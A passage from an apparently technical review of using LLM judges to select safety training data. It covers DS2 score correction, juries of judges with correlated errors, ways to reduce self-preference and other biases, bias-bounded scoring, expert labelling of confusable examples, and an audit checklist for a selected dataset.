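The values of $a$ and $b$ are the two solutions of $x^2 - sx + r = 0$, where

$$s = \frac{0.3078 - 0.54 \times 0.378}{0.378 - 0.54^2} = 1.2, \qquad r = 1.2 \times 0.54 - 0.378 = 0.27$$

The solutions are 0.3 and 0.9. A useful judge passes good examples more often than bad ones, so $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, and the first equation gives $q = 0.4$. The transition matrix is

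$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

with bad examples in the top row, good ones in the bottom row, fails in the left column and passes in the right.

In a pool of 1,000 examples, this judge passes 540, of which 180 are bad. Whether an example's neighbours passed helps identify the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a passed example is good 95% of the time if both neighbours also passed, but only 4% of the time if both failed. *LM-mixup* (2025) applies Bayes' rule directly to neighbours' scores.

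The method fails if the judge makes the same mistake on all the neighbours. Suppose the judge makes as many errors as before but always gives neighbours the same verdict, perhaps because the bad answers it passes all open with an apology and have similar embeddings. All three percentages are then 54%, and the equations give $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. These values mean that the judge never makes a mistake, so all 180 bad examples stay. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, which reuses the matrix, explicitly assumes that neighbours' scores are independent once their true quality is fixed.

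Two other assumptions in DS2 look doubtful for safety data. It uses one matrix for the whole pool, but a judge with a style bias makes different errors on different styles. It also assumes that neighbours deserve the same score, but they may not, since adding one dangerous instruction to a safe answer may barely change its embedding.

The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 of 300,000 general examples and averaged its scores on five tests.

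| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.7 |
| Random 10,000 (average of three draws) | 57.4 |
| DS2 without the score correction | 59.2 to 60.7 |
| DS2 | 60.2 to 61.4 |

*Ranges cover three judges.*

Training on the 3.3% of the data that DS2 selected beat training on the whole pool. But a random 3.3% came within 0.3 points of the whole pool, so most of the pool added very little. The correction contributed 0.4 to 1.2 points, less than the rest of the selection procedure. The judges scored rarity, complexity and informativeness, and none of the five tests measured refusals of harmful requests, so it is unclear how much DS2 would help with safety data.

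The paper also reports that corrected scores agree more closely with those of neighbouring examples. With Llama as the judge, the share of examples whose scores differed from their neighbours' by an average of at most one point rose from 58% to 79%. This is weak evidence that the corrections were right, because DS2 replaces scores that disagree with their neighbours'.

### Juries of several judges

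A jury takes the majority vote of several judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries on their safety pairs. The juries agreed with people 70% or 71% of the time, compared with an average of 67% for single judges and 71% for the best one. The most robust jury combined Command R Plus, which apologies barely affected, with Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, which have opposite position biases. Apologies and position still influenced its verdicts, even though Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had chosen its members using results from the same pairs.

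Voting among several judges can cancel a position bias if some favour the first answer and others the second. It helps less with a bias toward apologies, because ten of the eleven judges favoured them at least slightly.

The value of a jury depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the jury contains about as much information as

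$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of questions about how sentences relate, each with labels from 100 people. On the first set the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above $1/\rho$, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The jury was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on one set and 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate on the others.

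More accurate judges can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a general benchmark, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so on either set the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

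Related judges are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output or verdicts. But judges from different companies can share errors to a similar degree. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between frontier and smaller open-weight judges. Strong models may all get the easy cases right and fail on the same difficult ones. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels, which would mark every judge that gave the right answer as wrong.

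These correlations matter for a filter that requires judges to agree. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe answers and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. With an error correlation of 0.56, both miss

$$0.1^2 + 0.56 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.060$$

or 6%, so the second judge removes less than half of the unsafe answers that the first one missed.

Running more copies of one model helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of at least 0.94 among copies of Qwen3 judges. Using five copies of the smallest Qwen3 judge instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, taking the median score of several judges did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets.

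A jury can still protect a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information by combining six frontier judges with five open-weight ones. This jury was right on 71.3% of the safety pairs, against 68.0% for the three frontier judges. On RewardBench, the three frontier judges did better (93.3% against 91.5%). Before choosing a jury, a developer can use a small set of trusted labels to find which judges' errors overlap.

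### Reducing self-preference and other known biases

Hiding signs of authorship has a limited effect on self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more completely. They suggest that judges can recognise their own text by its meaning as well as its wording.

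Changing the judge's instructions can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had a judge compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, choose a winner on each, and take the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four judges that strongly favoured their own answers. The reduction was 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

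A developer who can run the judge model directly can also change its internal activity. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the activity in one direction. On news summaries, this reversed up to 97% of the cases in which a judge had wrongly preferred its own text. A vector that made the judge rate all its own writing lower would also reverse these cases, so a developer should also count how many justified preferences for its own text the vector reverses.

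Comparing a judge's confidence with human labels can help correct several biases at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) compares the judge's stated confidence that one answer is better with how often people choose that answer. If people choose the longer answer only 65% of the time when the judge is 80% confident in it, the method, CallM, lowers the judge's confidence to about 65% in such cases. It makes similar adjustments for many groups of comparisons at once, and can find groups from the answers' embeddings without a list of known biases.

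Across five datasets, CallM reduced the median error from position bias by about 64%, from length bias by 60% and from bias towards the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Specifying which biases to look for reduced the errors further. CallM's mathematical guarantee covers a bias only if the embeddings and scores contain enough information to detect it, and the guarantee is weaker for rare groups.

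CallM also reproduces the preferences in people's labels. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the five datasets, the labels recorded which answer people found more helpful, so a judge calibrated on them could learn to prefer answers that help with dangerous requests. To use CallM for safety selection, a developer would need safety labels and would have to adapt the method to score single answers, because it works only on pairs.

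### Limiting how far a bias can move the scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, set a limit on the effect of a bias without using human labels. They alter answers in ways that shouldn't matter, such as their formatting, and measure the root-mean-square change in the scores, $\Delta$. Then they shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. If $M(D)$ and $M(D')$ are the final scores for the original and altered batches, the guarantee is

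$$\Pr\big(\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big) \le \delta$$

where $\tau$ is the largest acceptable change and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it.

To meet this guarantee with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the shrunken scores must have a $\Delta$ below $\tau/\sqrt{2/\delta}$, which is about 0.035. If the original $\Delta$ is 0.5, each score's distance from the centre has to shrink to 7% of its original value. A one-point gap between two examples then becomes 0.07. The guarantee holds for any amount of noise up to a maximum, so it doesn't come from the noise.

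The method is a poor fit for selecting training data because shrinking reduces differences in quality as much as differences caused by bias, and leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer who keeps the top 5% would therefore get the same examples, apart from random changes near the cut-off caused by the noise. In tests with four judges, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings, but those rankings were also biased.

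The guarantee applies to one fixed batch and to the biases the developer measured, along with any unmeasured biases whose effects are no larger. It doesn't cover accuracy, and in practice it depends on a good estimate of $\Delta$. That estimate may be the most useful part for selection because it shows which score differences are too small to trust.

### Sending experts the most confusable examples

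Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google chooses which advertisements experts label when it trains classifiers for unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large collection of advertisements, for example as clickbait or harmless. The system clusters the two groups separately and, where their clusters overlap, finds pairs of very similar advertisements with different labels. Experts then label these pairs. Google trains the model on some of the experts' labels and tests it on the rest, repeating the process until the model stops improving.

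Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowdsourced labels | Under 500 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
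| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a good deal, but the smaller one hardly improved at all. Choosing confusable examples may not be the main reason for the improvement. The expert labels were also more reliable than the crowdsourced ones, and about 40% of the expert-labelled examples were unsafe, compared with about 5% of the crowdsourced ones. Comparing the chosen examples with a random sample of the same size, also labelled by experts and with the same share of unsafe examples, would have isolated the effect of choosing confusable ones.

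The experiment also trained a classifier that only has to label advertisements, whereas an assistant has to write good answers, so the method would transfer most directly to the judge. A developer could find similar examples that received very different scores, ask experts to score them, and use the experts' scores to correct the judge or rewrite its rubric. This would complement DS2, which tends to assume that such differences are errors. But if the judge makes the same mistake on a whole group of similar examples, their scores won't differ and the experts won't see them, so experts should also check a random sample.

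### An audit for a selected dataset

A team can look for most of these problems with six checks. The first three need only the scores and labels the team already has, so they should come before any new training.

| Check | What it detects | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates by topic and source | Groups that selection removes unusually often | Whether the judge was wrong or the examples were worse |
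| Share of examples with the top score | Ties that force an arbitrary choice | Whether the tied examples differ in quality |
| Correlations between criteria | Criteria that may add little independent information | Whether the overlap is halo or a real link |
| People's scores for a sample of rejected examples | Good examples that the judge wrongly rejects | Harmful examples that it accepts |
| Several random baselines of equal size | Whether selection improves the trained model | Which part of the selection helped or harmed it |
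| A grader unrelated to the judge | Improvements that depend on the judge's own errors | Errors that both models make |

Comparisons of pass rates should allow for chance. In the earlier example of a topic with 410 candidates, 24 were expected to pass, and chance alone would rarely bring that number below 14. If only 8 pass, the team should have people score some of the rejected examples on that topic. The same comparison works for features of style, such as stock refusals.

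The human reviewers should not see the judge's scores. A sample of 300 rejected examples is enough to find a large problem. If reviewers consider 30 of them good enough to keep, the true share of wrongly rejected examples is probably between 7% and 14%. In STAR-1's pool, where the filter rejected 38,593 examples, 10% would be about 3,900, more than the 2,368 that passed. The team should take extra examples from rare topics, because a simple random sample may contain only two or three from each.

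Reviewers should also read the accepted examples, since this is the most direct way to find harmful answers that the judge missed. Reading 1,000 examples at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, so a team that selects a small set can check all of it.

The random baselines can follow the comparison proposed earlier for STAR-1, with at least three draws and equal numbers of updates. The team should measure the safety rate and over-refusal for each set, and have people read the answers that the judge and the unrelated grader label differently.
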